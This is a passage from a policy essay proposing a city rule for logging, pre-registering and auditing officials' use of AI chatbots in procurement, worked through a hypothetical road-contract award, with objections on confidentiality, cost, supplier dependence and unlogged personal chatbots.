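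The most important choice is to apply the rule when someone asks the question, not when someone relies on the answer. The National Archives' approach leaves out the 18 unused answers because nobody relied on them, but they expose selective reporting. The rule also covers assessing a single bid, because a model can influence an award without naming a winner. TRAX's lawsuit, for example, is about one alleged weakness. Correcting a memo's grammar would not trigger the rule. The $100,000 threshold is an example, and most cities could use a limit already in their purchasing rules.

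The fourth clause has to work without provider signatures because the largest providers don't appear to offer them. Until they do, the contractor's signed log would be the main evidence, and the contractor could rewrite an answer before signing it. The city could reduce that risk by requiring in the contract that the contractor give the auditor direct access to the provider's records.

A rule that names who may check the evidence avoids a gap in the EU's Code. The European Commission lets companies limit a detector to the people who will see the content, if safeguards keep the content from spreading further. In an office tool, a company could let the manager use the detector but not bidder B.

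As in King County's guidance, the retention period for an AI record depends on its content and purpose. The AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for a road contract, because bidder B might not discover a problem until the work goes wrong.

The draft does not automatically cancel an award when records are missing. Cancellation would punish bidder A for a mistake by city staff and give losing bidders a reason to look for gaps in the paperwork. If the loss is discovered after the award, the city should decide whether the remaining reasons are good enough to support the award.

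The 48-hour limit comes from the AI Act's rule for police searches. Suppose a flood washes out a road on a Saturday night and the officer asks a chatbot on a personal phone which of two repair firms to call. The officer could hire a firm immediately, but would have to hand over the chat by Monday night.

### The road contract under the draft rule

Suppose the city adopts the rule before it invites bids. The purchasing department writes the question "Which bid offers better value under the published criteria, and why?" It chooses a model version and plans ten runs, listing bid A first in five and bid B first in the other five, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

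The department publishes a hash of the plan combined with a random number when it invites bids. It withholds the plan itself until after the award because bidders might otherwise write their proposals to suit the model. It then reveals the plan and the random number so that anyone can confirm that staff didn't change the question after reading the bids.

On 1 December, the tool makes the ten runs, and the model recommends B in nine and A in one. The briefing to the mayor must include that count, so the officer can't send only the answer for A. If the model recommends A in 10% of independent runs, the chance that it recommends A in at least six of the ten is about one in 6,800. With 20 unrestricted tries, the officer would have an 88% chance of getting at least one A.

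The officer may still recommend A, because the rule doesn't require anyone to follow the model's advice. The officer may know, for example, that bidder B abandoned a similar job two years ago. But the officer would have to present the recommendation as their own judgement, and the manager would have to sign reasons that the mayor could assess.

If bid B's price page failed to upload, the officer would log the reason, keep the failed runs in the log, and repeat all ten with the complete documents. Repeating only the runs that favoured B would let the officer keep the one run that favoured A and try again for more.

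A poor plan could still distort the result. Weeks before any bids arrive, someone who expects the incumbent to bid could write a question that heavily weights local experience. The hash would prove only that the wording was fixed in advance. Bidder B would see the question after the award and could challenge it then, so the department should have someone outside the purchasing team review the plan first.

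### Objections to requiring proof

Confidentiality is a concern because officers may put prices, personal data or legal advice into a prompt. Under the European Commission's Code, companies should weigh privacy and security before logging anything, and any logging must respect the protection of journalists' sources. The draft rule would show bidders and the public much less than the auditor sees. It would still create sensitive records that a hacker could steal, so the city should delete session records promptly when their retention period ends.

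Staff may also be less candid if they expect to see their questions in a newspaper. Kyle's release made public what "once seemed like private musings", according to johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*. Federal guidance from the National Archives leaves room for private thinking by excluding material that staff keep only for personal convenience, as FedScoop reported.

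The draft rule would not apply to most musings of this kind. Kyle's question about antimatter, for example, did not assess options for a decision. But an officer might stop asking a model to criticise the bid they prefer, because the criticism would be in the log if that bid won. That would be a loss, since such questions can improve a decision. Allowing extra questions with a stated reason should help, if auditors don't treat every critical answer as evidence of wrongdoing.

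Cost is a common objection to AI rules in general. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendments only allowed more time to comply. The European Union acknowledged that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected.

The draft rule is much narrower than the AI Act, and software would do most of the logging. Staff time would probably cost more than storage. If the city made 200 covered decisions a year and the auditor spent two hours on each, the work would take 400 hours, or about a fifth of a full-time job. A small town could set a higher threshold or share an auditor with its neighbours. If staff used a separate tool for official work, the city could also avoid the expense of sorting mixed accounts, which is why the first request for Kyle's chats failed.

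Any such rule would also make the city depend on its suppliers. The AI Act allows for this by requiring organisations to keep only the logs under their control. A large city can refuse to buy a tool that doesn't give it the records, but a small town may have to accept whatever is available. Running an open-weight model would give the city control of the whole record, but the city would need the skills to run it securely.

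Signed paperwork could also make the advice look more reliable than it is. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The Department of the Interior (2026) warns in its policy on generative AI that more consistent output isn't necessarily reliable. So even if nine out of ten recommendations favoured B, that would not prove B was the better bid.

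The manager's signed reasons are meant to address this problem. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, says that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. It recommends recording who reviewed the system's work, what authority they had and when they should have intervened. But a manager could still copy the model's reasons and sign them without reading the bids. The auditor could compare the two texts but would struggle to prove that the manager hadn't thought about the reasons.

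The draft rule is weakest against staff who use a chatbot other than the city's. The Army's guidance warns that people can use AI tools to get around records and freedom-of-information rules on a large scale. Stricter rules for the city's tool would make staff more tempted to use an unlogged chatbot on a personal phone.

An officer who left a session off the signed list of runs would at least be making a false statement, and the city could discipline them if it found out. An officer could still get arguments for A from a chatbot on a phone and present them as their own. The city would probably never find out, but the mayor could judge those arguments on their merits, without being told that an AI had recommended A.
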